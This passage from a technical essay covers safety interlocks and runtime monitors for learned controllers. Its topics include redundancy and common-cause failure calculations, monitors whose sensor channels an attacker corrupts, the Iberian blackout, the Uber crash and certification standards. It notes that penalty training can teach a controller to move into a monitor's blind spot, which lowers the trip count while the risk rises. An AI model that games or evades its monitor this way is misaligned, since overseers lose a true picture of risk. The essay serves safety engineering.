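N-version programming is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions easy to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions from one model may well share more misconceptions than the students' versions did. The same concern applies to a learned monitor trained on the same data as the controller. Giving a monitor a different job usually makes it more independent than having someone else write it. The signal monitor compares voltages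 with a table and never works out a timing plan, so it has few chances to repeat the timing computer's mistakes.

### How shared failures limit redundancy

Hardware can fail together too, and here the cost is easier to calculate. An interlock does nothing visible until a demand, so it can sit broken for months. Suppose that dangerous failures which no self-test detects arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a technician tests the interlock every T hours and repairs it at once. The probability that it is broken t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when that number is small. This rises steadily from zero to λT, so its average is

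λT/2.

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, and certification standards use bands of it to define safety integrity levels for rarely needed functions. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), it is

2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088,

so the interlock would miss about one demand in 114.

Now add a second, identical channel, so that either one can trip the system. If the two are fully independent, the probability that both are broken at time t is (λt)², which averages

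(λT)²/3 = 0.01752²/3 ≈ 0.0001.

Squaring 0.0088 gives 0.00008, which is slightly too low because each channel is most likely to be broken just before its test, and both are tested at the same time of year.

Suppose instead that 10% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as damp in a shared cabinet. Those failures contribute as much as a single interlock with a tenth of the failure rate would, which is 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088. The other 90% contribute (0.9 × 0.01752)²/3 ≈ 0.00008. The total is about 0.00096.

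| Arrangement | From separate failures | From shared failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | – | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, nothing shared | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Two channels, 10% shared | 0.00008 | 0.00088 | 0.00096 |
| Two channels, 5% shared | 0.00009 | 0.00044 | 0.00053 |
| Three channels, 10% shared | 0.000001 | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |

Adding a third channel hardly helps, but halving the shared fraction nearly halves the total. Testing the two channels six months apart also brings the total down to about 0.0005, provided a technician who finds one channel broken checks the other immediately. The shared fraction is hard to measure because shared failures are rare, so engineers often have to estimate it by judgement.

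The formula works best when demands are rarer than tests, but a learned controller may make demands more often. A controller that needs its interlock every 1,000 hours creates nearly nine demands a year. If the single channel breaks, the next demand will probably come before the next test and cause an accident before anyone finds the fault. The accident rate is then close to the interlock's own failure rate of two per million hours, which is 20 times the target in the first section. A daily automatic test that caught every dangerous failure would reduce the accident rate to about 2.4 per hundred million hours, which meets the target.

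These figures cover parts that break but not design faults present from the start, which AECL's 10⁻¹¹ figure also left out. Leveson and Turner warn that such analyses tend to exclude whatever is hard to quantify, even when it matters more than everything they include.

### When the measurements are false

Two monitors on separate hardware will still fail together if both rely on the same false reading. Al-Eryani sets out the conditions under which a monitor can decide correctly when to switch even though an attacker controls some of its measurements. Al-Eryani considers a mobile phone network in which a learned controller manages the radio equipment and many measurements come from handsets that anyone can buy.

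If an attacker can control any q measurement channels, the monitor needs enough channels that the rest would still determine whether the system is safe after any 2q are removed. The number is 2q rather than q because the false channels can't be identified in advance. If a tank has two thermometers and they disagree, for example, there is no way to tell which is wrong. Three thermometers can tolerate one false reading, and five can tolerate two.

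Al-Eryani proves that, for measurements without noise, this condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that does not override the learned controller until the system reaches the switching limit. Without it, a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce identical readings, which the monitor cannot tell apart however much computing power it has.

Designers can make the condition easier to meet by requiring the monitor to determine less about the network. It needs to determine only which side of the safety limit the network is on, not the network's full state. In Al-Eryani's example, a monitor that had to determine the full state could tolerate one corrupted channel. One that checked each cell for an outage could tolerate two, and one that checked only the total load could tolerate three.

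Protected sensors help even more. If engineers know in advance which channels an attacker can't influence, and those channels are sufficient alone, the monitor still works when all the others are false. In the example, three protected counters raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels from two to six. Digital signatures can't replace protected sensors, because they show where a reading came from but not whether it is misleading. For example, a handset can accurately report poor reception that its owner has deliberately caused. A monitor that reads only messages from the software agents it supervises has no protected channel, so it can't tolerate even one corrupted source.

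If the condition fails, the designer has to give something up. The monitor can compute every state consistent with its readings and trip if any of them is dangerous. This preserves safety but lets an attacker cause nuisance trips when the system is near its limit. Such trips are acceptable at an intersection but a serious problem in a phone network that carries emergency calls. Even when the condition holds, an attacker who can push the real system to its limit can make the interlock take over at will.

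Al-Eryani found that an error of a fraction of a percent in the network model could change the calculated tolerance by a factor of three, so engineers should not treat "tolerates two corrupted channels" as a fixed property of a design. Attackers have targeted industrial safety systems themselves, so a monitor's settings and maintenance connections need protection as well as its sensors.

### Letting the safety layer use learned perception

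The drawback of strict separation is that a simple monitor often lacks information that the learned system has. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem for self-driving cars. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which puts a conventional obstacle detector beside the learned one. The conventional detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and is proven to detect any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the safety layer has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for a car parked safely in the next lane.

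The new design gives the safety layer the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. The paper lets the safety layer use a learned output only if that output neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, and lane detection meets both conditions. If the safety layer used an output that feeds the detector, such as a shared step that cleans up the images, one error there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss an obstacle. The paper excludes outputs that depend on the detector because its analysis does not cover the loop they would create.

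The team tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided every time | Finished every run |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped every time | Finished 1 run in 10 |
| With learned lane boundaries | Stopped every time | Finished 7 runs in 10 |

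The safety layer can also send its findings back to the learned planner, so the planner can change course before the brakes come on. In a separate simulator, the car with this feedback finished 29 of 39 runs in which there was an obstacle in its lane. Sending information in this direction carries little risk, because the safety layer still checks the new plan and can override it.

Using the learned lane boundaries is riskier. If they are wrong by a metre, the safety layer may assign a lorry straight ahead to the next lane and only release the throttle. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the design is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane and obstacle detection fail together, but call the added risk marginal. That risk depends on how often a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both functions have failed, the lane error alone might cause an accident 10% of the time and the missed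 obstacle alone 50%. With these assumed rates, the paper's formulas give an accident risk of 55% with no safety layer and 10% with Perception Simplex. If the lane error misleads the new safety layer half the time, the risk is 32.5%.

The paper argues that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. That is true, but with Perception Simplex a car that has misjudged its lane will still brake for a lorry in front of it. The independence rule also has a gap, because it forbids a path from one function to the other but not a common source for both. In the tested system, one learned model produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or snow could easily spoil both at once. The tests could not reveal this, because they assumed correct lane detection and working sensors, with no other traffic.

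Lane boundaries are still useful to the safety layer, since a car that keeps braking for parked vehicles endangers the traffic behind it. A designer could keep most of that benefit by taking the boundaries from a stored map and satellite positioning, which glare does not affect. If the boundaries have to come from the learned system, the safety layer should still brake for any object directly in the car's path, whichever lane the model places that object in.

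## Which harms can an interlock not prevent?

An interlock cannot prevent a harm that its monitor cannot measure, or one that continues after the system stops, even if the monitor is completely independent of the controller.

An interlock may fail to prevent a harm if it doesn't detect the danger, can't force the system to change state, has no harmless state to force it into, acts too late, or is switched off.

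1. Engineers can state the harm in quantities that the monitor measures. A signal monitor reads lamp voltages, so it cannot detect a side street that never gets a green.
2. A safe state exists, and the system can reach it. An airliner over the Atlantic has no such state, because it crashes if its flight controls simply shut down.
3. There is time to reach the safe state. Braking cannot save a car from a lorry that pulls out within its stopping distance.
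4. The monitor has its own means of forcing the safe state. If a signal monitor could only ask the timing computer to turn off a green, a switch stuck in the conducting state would keep the lamp lit.
5. Trips are rare and cheap enough that people leave the monitor on. The Therac-25 stopped so often that its operators pressed the proceed key out of habit, even while it was overdosing a patient.

Engineers can check an interlock's timing and its path to the actuator on a test bench. It is harder to check whether the safe state is safe, because that depends on what surrounds the machine.

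### Systems that have to keep running

If a system cannot stop, its fallback controller has to do the main controller's job. A fallback flight controller has to fly the aircraft in any weather until it lands, while the relay in a signal monitor only has to open once.

The longer the fallback is in control, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose it fails on average once in 100,000 hours of use. The chance of failure is about one in 72 million during a five-second emergency stop in a car, but about one in 33,000 during a three-hour diversion to the nearest airport, over 2,000 times as high. Engineers therefore have to verify a fallback that runs for hours almost as thoroughly as a main controller, and the interlock loses some of its appealing simplicity.

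Unlike a relay that opens when it loses power, the fallback also needs working sensors, power and actuators. It will probably share some of these with the main controller, since an aircraft has only one set of wings and control surfaces.

Some safe states are safe only for a while. Turning off the pump of an artificial pancreas prevents an insulin overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill. Shutting down a nuclear reactor can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off about 6% of its full-power heat at first and needs cooling for days. In both cases the interlock only gives people time to respond, so designers need to specify how long the safe state lasts and who has to act before it ends.

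### When protecting the parts brings down the whole

Most parts of a power grid can stop safely, but the grid as a whole has to keep running. A solar farm that disconnects when the voltage is too high protects its own equipment, but on 28 April 2025 a cascade of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal and left more than 50 million people without power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

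The way a grid controls its voltage helps explain why the disconnections spread. In an alternating-current network, some equipment stores energy and returns it many times a second, and engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power. Nearby voltage falls when equipment absorbs reactive power and rises when equipment produces it. A heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power, but a lightly loaded one can produce it. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that reactive power cannot travel far, so each region has to control its own voltage.

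Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, and the voltage around it rose.

In the half hour before the collapse, operators stopped two oscillations on the grid by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. These steps reduced the power on each line, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, small generators began to disconnect, and the voltage rose again. The larger disconnections followed within seconds.

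| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | Protection cuts the alternating-current lines to France | – |
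| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens and the grid collapses | – |

Each disconnection removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and lightened the load on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage at the plants still connected. In a simple model, suppose that losing one megawatt raises the voltage enough to disconnect another r megawatts. An initial loss of L megawatts then grows to

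L + rL + r²L + … = L/(1 − r), if r is less than 1.

Suppose each megawatt lost causes the protection at other plants to disconnect another r megawatts. With r = 0.5, losing 100 megawatts leads to a total loss of 200 megawatts, and with r = 0.9 the total is 1,000 megawatts. If r is 1 or more, the cascade continues until there is nothing left to disconnect. An engineer who sets the protection at one plant cannot work out r, because it depends on the settings at all the others.

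Some of the disconnections were not justified even locally. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which goes through the panel's report, says that some plants had trip settings below the required limits and that some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to Bialek, the Spanish transmission voltage was below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, and plants should not disconnect below that level.

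Other plants may have faced a real overvoltage. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, reviewed the evidence for two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa. Its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that fast voltage changes on the 400-kilovolt network caused overvoltage on the 220-kilovolt side of the substations that collect power from many renewable plants. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928-megawatt group.

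Even correct settings would have left little room, because Spain sometimes let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some plants were required to stay connected only up to that voltage.

The grid's system-wide protection did not help either. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers when the frequency falls, because that normally means there is too little generation. The scheme worked as designed, but it measured frequency, and the danger was high voltage. The disconnected customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have prevented the blackout.

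Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have lowered the voltage. About 42% of shunt reactor capacity in Spain was disconnected at 12:32. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand, and the cascade was too fast for that.

The trips that cut the lines to France did limit the damage by keeping the disturbance out of the rest of Europe. Disconnecting there was the right response, even though it left Spain and Portugal isolated.

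The panel's recommendations would reduce r or stop the cascade sooner. They include having generators actively control voltage, switching shunt reactors automatically, checking protection settings, and updating the grid's emergency plans to respond to fast voltage changes. Portugal already required renewable plants above one megawatt to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problems until the collapse in Spain caused its grid to fail too. Designers of any large group of machines with interlocks should ask what happens when many of them trip at once.

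### Harm that builds up through permitted actions

Spain's grid also has transformers that adjust voltage by moving a mechanical contact called a tap changer. They reacted too slowly to help because engineers had set them to ignore small or brief changes. Bialek explains that tap changers wear out if they move too often.

Wear builds up even though no single movement does noticeable damage. Suppose a tap changer lasts 100,000 movements, or 27 years at ten a day. A learned controller that moved it every five minutes to keep the voltage slightly steadier would wear it out in under a year, and a monitor that checked only the voltage would never trip.

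An interlock that limits a rate can also fail to prevent slow depletion. Suppose a town may pump up to 100 cubic metres of groundwater an hour, and rain replaces 80. At the permitted limit, the reserve shrinks by about 175,000 cubic metres a year. A reserve of a million cubic metres would be gone in under six years, and a monitor on the pumping rate would never detect a violation.

Designers can often solve this by giving the monitor a memory. It adds up the cost of each action and trips when the total reaches a budget:

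C(t + 1) = C(t) + cost of the latest action, with a trip when C reaches B.

The monitor can then check the total C like any other quantity. A limit of 20 movements a day would make the tap changer last almost 14 years. But the controller might reach that limit by noon, and freezing the tap changer until midnight could let the voltage drift out of range, so the designer has to reserve some movements for the fallback.

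A groundwater monitor could measure the water level directly. It would have to act long before the well ran dry, because a town without water is not in a safe state. If the town reduced pumping to 60 cubic metres an hour, the groundwater would recover only as slowly as it had fallen.

Unfairness is harder to monitor because detecting it requires comparing how different people are treated. Suppose pedestrians wait 20 seconds at the signals in one neighbourhood and 60 seconds in another, both within a 90-second limit. To detect the gap, the monitor would need records from both places, and someone would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether a busy crossing should count for more than a quiet one. Switching the signals to flashing operation would not make up for the time pedestrians had already lost.

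These harms usually grow slowly, so people have time to find them in a monthly review and change the controller. Interlocks are more useful for harms that happen faster than anyone can respond.

### The Uber car with its emergency braking switched off

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but the emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

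The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the two companies' reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

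Uber's own software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the software held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car was travelling at 63 km/h when it hit her.

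By the time the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber limited how hard the automated system could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h if it had braked at once within those limits, or at about 35 km/h with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash.

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

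Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's path. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB nevertheless found that turning the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

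Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed road tests that December. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h. Engineers who add a learned controller to an existing machine should resolve such conflicts first, while the built-in protection is still on. A signal monitor needs no priority rules because it cuts the power to the lamps.

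### Does an interlock make people accept a worse controller?

A company that has an interlock may release a controller that it would otherwise have kept improving. Uber similarly reduced its human backup in autumn 2017, when it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test cars. It justified the change by saying that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's task. If an interlock leads a company to accept a controller that needs the interlock ten times as often, ten times as many dangerous situations will get past it.

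The best reply is that an operator can count and cap demands on the interlock much more easily than demands on a person's attention. If the controller exceeds the cap, the operator withdraws it. The signal monitor follows a rule of this kind when it latches after repeated communication failures.

Counting protection trips is useful only if someone has to act on the count. Overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before the blackout, which EPRI calls a symptom of a systemic problem with voltage control. The expert panel now recommends a routine check after every unexpected generator trip.

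Operators can also reduce the number of trips without improving safety, by making the monitor less sensitive or adding a delay like Uber's. A cap therefore works only if the company that benefits from the controller cannot change the monitor's settings or waive the cap. With those protections, the objection is a good reason to regulate how companies use interlocks, but not to do without them.

### Controllers that work close to the limit

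A learned controller that operates close to a safety limit will generally place more demands on the interlock, because small disturbances are enough to push the system over the limit. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, a controller that stays four standard deviations from the limit will let the system exceed it about 0.003% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figure is 2.3%, about 700 times as much. Training often pushes controllers toward a limit, since the fastest route or the cheapest setting tends to lie near one.

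How much a controller relies on the monitor depends on whether it is penalized in training for triggering it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind an ideal filter can reach the best performance possible within the safety limits, even if its training does not account for the filter. The result applies to the controller and filter together, so the controller may still depend on the filter. This happened with the pendulum networks that Phan and colleagues trained without penalties.

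Other researchers have therefore trained controllers to avoid triggering interventions. The method in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reduces the controller's reward according to the difference between the action it proposed and the one the filter allowed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the filter they will use when they play, so they experience the effects of each override and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

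*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) shows that the performance lost to such penalties depends on how often the monitor would override the best possible controller. Training a controller to avoid overrides therefore sacrifices more performance when the monitor is cautious.

If the monitor's sensor has a blind spot, a penalty could also teach the controller to move into the blind spot instead of away from the danger. The demand rate would then fall while the risk rose, so engineers should check a falling rate against a sensor that was not used in training.

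## How are interlocks and runtime assurance certified?

Assessors usually certify the interlock as a complete safety function, from sensor to actuator, and treat the learned controller as a source of demands on it. Industrial standards set numerical reliability targets for the interlock, while aviation standards specify how thoroughly engineers must develop each part. For American traffic signals, road agencies approve the equipment and test it regularly, but no national standard specifies what difference a learned controller makes.

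### What an assessor needs to see

Suppose a learned controller adjusts the inlet valve of a gas tank that can safely hold 12 bar. An interlock with its own pressure sensor closes a second valve when the pressure reaches 10 bar. The owner wants an assessor to confirm that the interlock meets IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, suggests presenting the evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. Independent bodies certify systems against the standard, since IEC does not do so itself.

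The owner starts with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the tank could burst and estimates how often each would happen without the interlock. Under the draft, the analysis must also consider malicious acts, such as someone raising the trip pressure over the network.

The next step is to allocate the risk reduction. If the owner will tolerate one burst in 1,000 years and the controller would overfill the tank once in ten years, the interlock has to stop at least 99 of every 100 overfills. A relief valve could provide part of that reduction. Allocation moves most of the safety claim from the controller to the interlock, but the claim that the controller would overfill the tank only once in ten years still needs evidence.

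To check that the interlock is independent of the controller, the assessor traces each sensor, valve, power supply and password to see what the two share. The assessor must be independent too. In the current edition, a person who did not work on the project may assess an interlock at the lowest safety integrity level (SIL), but the highest level requires a separate organisation. The draft adds similar minimum levels of independence for the people who verify and validate the design.

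This interlock is easy to verify because its logic is one comparison and its safe state is a closed valve. For a Simplex design, the assessor would also need a proof that the fallback controller can recover from every state in its region, and measurements showing that the real machine behaves like the model in that proof. The delivery robot that strayed 11 metres from its path had such a proof, but the robot did not behave like the model.

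An interlock must act fast enough even in the worst case. If the controller opens its valve fully, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a second, so it takes at least 4 seconds to climb from the trip point of 10 bar to the limit of 12 bar. The interlock's sensor takes up to 0.5 seconds to respond, its logic takes 0.1 seconds and its valve takes 2 seconds to close, so the pressure peaks at 11.3 bar. If the interlock's valve stiffens with age and takes 4 seconds to close, the pressure reaches 12.3 bar, which exceeds the limit even though every part has worked. Technicians should therefore measure the valve's closing time when they test it.

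The coverage of a periodic test matters as much as its frequency. Suppose the interlock matches the single channel in the earlier redundancy example, with 2 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, half of them in the valve. With a full test every year, its probability of failure on demand is 0.0088. But closing the valve interrupts production, so technicians may be tempted to simulate a high pressure and check only that the logic sends the command. Valve failures could then stay hidden until someone replaces the valve. If that took ten years, the probability of failure on demand would rise to almost 0.05, and the interlock would miss about one overfill in 21.

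### One device, two safety levels

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). They are measured by the average probability of failure on demand when the safety function is needed no more than once a year, and by the rate of dangerous failures per hour when it is needed more often.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (up to one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands) |
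|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The IEC does not allow a failure target below the SIL 4 ranges for a single safety system, because it considers the lower limits of those ranges the best that fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

With a full test every year, the interlock on the gas tank falls in the SIL 2 band. If demands come more than once a year, the same interlock is rated by its hourly failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which falls in the SIL 1 band. The rating is lower because the annual test is much less useful when demands are frequent.

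For rare demands, the accident rate is roughly the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. At 0.5 demands a year, this gives 0.5 × 0.0088 = 0.0044 accidents a year, or one in about 230 years. The formula overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. At 20 demands a year, it gives one accident in less than six years, but the interlock breaks only once in 57 years on average, and each breakdown causes at most one accident if the owner repairs the interlock afterwards.

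A better formula counts only the breakdowns that a demand finds before the next test. If demands arrive at random, D times a year, and a technician tests the interlock once a year, the number of accidents a year is about

0.0175 × [1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D].

Here 0.0175 is the number of breakdowns a year, and the bracketed term is the chance that a demand arrives between a breakdown and the next test.

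| Demands a year | Years per accident, simple product | Years per accident, better formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,140 | 1,180 |
| 0.5 | 230 | 270 |
| 1 | 114 | 155 |
| 5 | 23 | 71 |
| 20 | 5.7 | 60 |

The simple product overestimates the accident rate, slightly at low demand rates and badly at high ones. An owner who relied on it could spend money on the wrong problem. At 20 demands a year, halving the interlock's failure rate halves the accident rate, but halving the demand rate barely reduces it.

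### Why the demand rate belongs in the safety case

Retraining can suddenly change a learned controller's demand rate. If the new version overfills the tank 20 times a year instead of once every two years, accidents become more than four times as frequent. The interlock's certificate would still show SIL 2 when it should show SIL 1, and an owner who leaves the demand rate out of the safety case may not notice.

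The safety case should therefore state a maximum demand rate, the evidence for it and what the owner will do if the controller exceeds it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a controller makes less than one demand a year requires running one tank for three years without a demand. A company with 100 similar tanks could collect three tank-years in 11 days, but those days would cover only one season's weather and perhaps one operating mode. Once the controller is running, the owner can check the rate by counting trips. If the true rate were one a year, four or more trips in a year would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so four trips are a good reason to withdraw the controller.

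Zheng and colleagues list certification throughout a system's life as an open problem for machines that contain foundation models. They want engineers to keep versioned specifications for the boundary between learned and conventional parts, and to update them along with the model, its training data and the evidence from operation. A demand limit would fit into such a specification, because each new version of the controller would need fresh evidence that it stays below the limit.

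Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a developer who does not want to certify a controller may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, however good its record is. The developer must support any claimed rate with operating experience, a recognised analysis or reliability data, and must keep the controller separate from the protection. IEC wrote the rule for conventional control systems, but it suits learned ones well. With the interlock from the gas tank, the lowest rate the developer may claim gives 10⁻⁵ × 0.0088 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ accidents an hour, just below the first section's target of 10⁻⁷.

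An owner can also stop relying on the demand rate. If the interlock's own hourly failure rate is below the accident target, it doesn't matter how often the controller misbehaves. For a target of 10⁻⁷ an hour, the interlock on the tank would have to be 20 times as reliable, which would put it in the SIL 3 band. This costs more, but the owner could then retrain the controller any number of times without revising this part of the safety case. The owner would still have to check for wear, since a valve that closes every day won't last as long as one that closes once a year.

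Frequent demands also affect when automatic self-tests receive credit. For a single-channel device, the 2010 edition credits a self-test that finds the fault and brings the system to its safe state before harm can occur. Under frequent demands, it also credits self-tests that run at least 100 times as often as the demands occur. If a controller needs its interlock every 1,000 hours, the self-test would have to run at least every ten hours to qualify this way, so a daily test would not be frequent enough.

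### Industrial plant

IEC 61508 is the parent of standards in many industries, and its second edition, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the final text of Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), as did voting on Part 2, which covers hardware. IEC has added requirements to Part 2 on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

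Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, which applies the same principles to the process industries. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of Part 1, with a 2017 amendment. It sets the same limit for an ordinary control system that places demands on the protection, whose dangerous failure rate cannot be assumed to be lower than 10⁻⁵ an hour. A safeguard that runs on an ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. A learned controller's built-in safety checks would therefore receive little credit, even if they worked well.

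An assessor accepts a SIL for the complete safety function. A manufacturer can sell a sensor as suitable for SIL 2, but the function achieves SIL 2 only if the logic unit and valve are also suitable and the parts are tested as often as the calculation assumes.

The numbers also leave out design mistakes, and IEC concedes that nobody can generally put a probability on those. Under its rules, a developer who meets all the design and checking requirements may still treat the numerical target as achieved. This is reasonable for a simple interlock, because an assessor can read all of its logic, but it would be much harder to justify for a monitor that contained a neural network.

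### Aircraft

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the American standards body ASTM International, is the closest aviation has to a standard for the Simplex architecture. The first edition, published in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the practice to aircraft in general. The practice places an "unassured" function, which may be a learned controller, beside an assured monitor, an assured switch and one or more assured recovery functions. The developer must show that the assured parts can keep the aircraft safe whatever the unassured function commands, and that they meet the level of assurance the hazard requires.

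The practice therefore gives the monitor explicit credit but doesn't set how much, so the developer has to agree on the amount with the aviation authority for each aircraft.

SAE International's guideline ARP4754B (2023) describes an older route, used for large civil aircraft. It grades development work from level A, the most rigorous, to level E. A function whose failure could destroy the aircraft normally needs level A. If two independent functions must both fail before that can happen, the developer may use level A for one and at least level C for the other, or level B for both.

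With a level A monitor, a learned flight controller might then need only level C evidence. This considerably reduces the work, but level C still requires the developer to trace the software to written requirements and test it against them, and a network's weights have no such requirements. Under ASTM's approach, the same controller would need no assurance of its own. The two documents can therefore require different levels of assurance for the same design, and the authority has to choose between them.

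Aviation authorities would also expect evidence on nuisance trips, because a monitor that always acts when needed but also pulls the aircraft up during landing is not certifiable.

### Traffic signals

Two main standards cover traffic signals in Europe. EN 12675:2017 sets functional safety requirements for signal controllers, including how they must respond to dangerous combinations of lights. EN 50556:2018 covers the whole signal system, including installation, testing and maintenance. National authorities choose from the performance classes in each standard, so one country may reject a fault response that another accepts.

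The monitor in a European signal is usually part of the controller, so the assessor has to find the boundary between them inside one cabinet or even on one circuit board. A manufacturer that adds a learned policy should be able to show that the safety circuits and their software are identical to the version an assessor has already examined. This is much simpler if the policy runs on a separate computer and sends requests to the controller.

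In the United States, AASHTO, ITE, and NEMA write the cabinet standard but do not certify, test or inspect products. Anyone who states that a monitor complies is solely responsible for that statement. The standard's design acceptance tests show that the design can withstand stresses such as voltage surges, shocks and vibration, and its production tests check the units that leave the factory.

State and city agencies then decide what to buy. Florida's transport department, for example, keeps a list of approved signal equipment, and an agency may run its own tests before installing a new model. None of these steps produces a SIL or a failure rate.

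Agencies also set their own intervals for testing monitors in service, and once a year is common. The technician fits a spare monitor and takes the original to a bench tester, which applies pairs of channels in turn and times each trip. Testing all 496 pairs of a 32-channel monitor takes about 17 minutes at two seconds a pair. The technician should use the memory key from the monitor's intersection so that the test also checks that intersection's table of permitted pairs. The bench test doesn't cover the relays in the cabinet, so someone must also force a fault at the intersection and check that the lights begin to flash.

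Annual tests can also give agencies the failure rate that the standards leave out. If monitors failed dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, a city with 1,000 of them would find 17 or 18 broken ones a year. A city that found 40 would know that its monitors were failing at more than twice that rate, and could test them more often. Few changes would do more to bring American practice in line with industry, because agencies already run the tests and would only need to collect the results.

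The table shows how much credit each set of rules gives a monitor.

| Field | Rules | Credit for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Industry in general | IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Explicit, as a SIL with a numerical range |
| Process plants | IEC 61511, 2016 edition with 2017 amendment | Explicit, as a SIL with a numerical range |
| Runtime assurance in aircraft | ASTM F3269, 2021 edition | Explicit in the design, but the authority judges its value |
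| Civil aircraft systems | ARP4754B, 2023 | Explicit, with a minimum level for the other function |
| European signals | EN 12675 (2017) and EN 50556 (2018) | Protection required, effect on a learned policy left to judgement |
| US signals | Federal manual, cabinet standards and agency rules | Monitor required, effect on a learned policy left to judgement |

### How the standards treat the learned part

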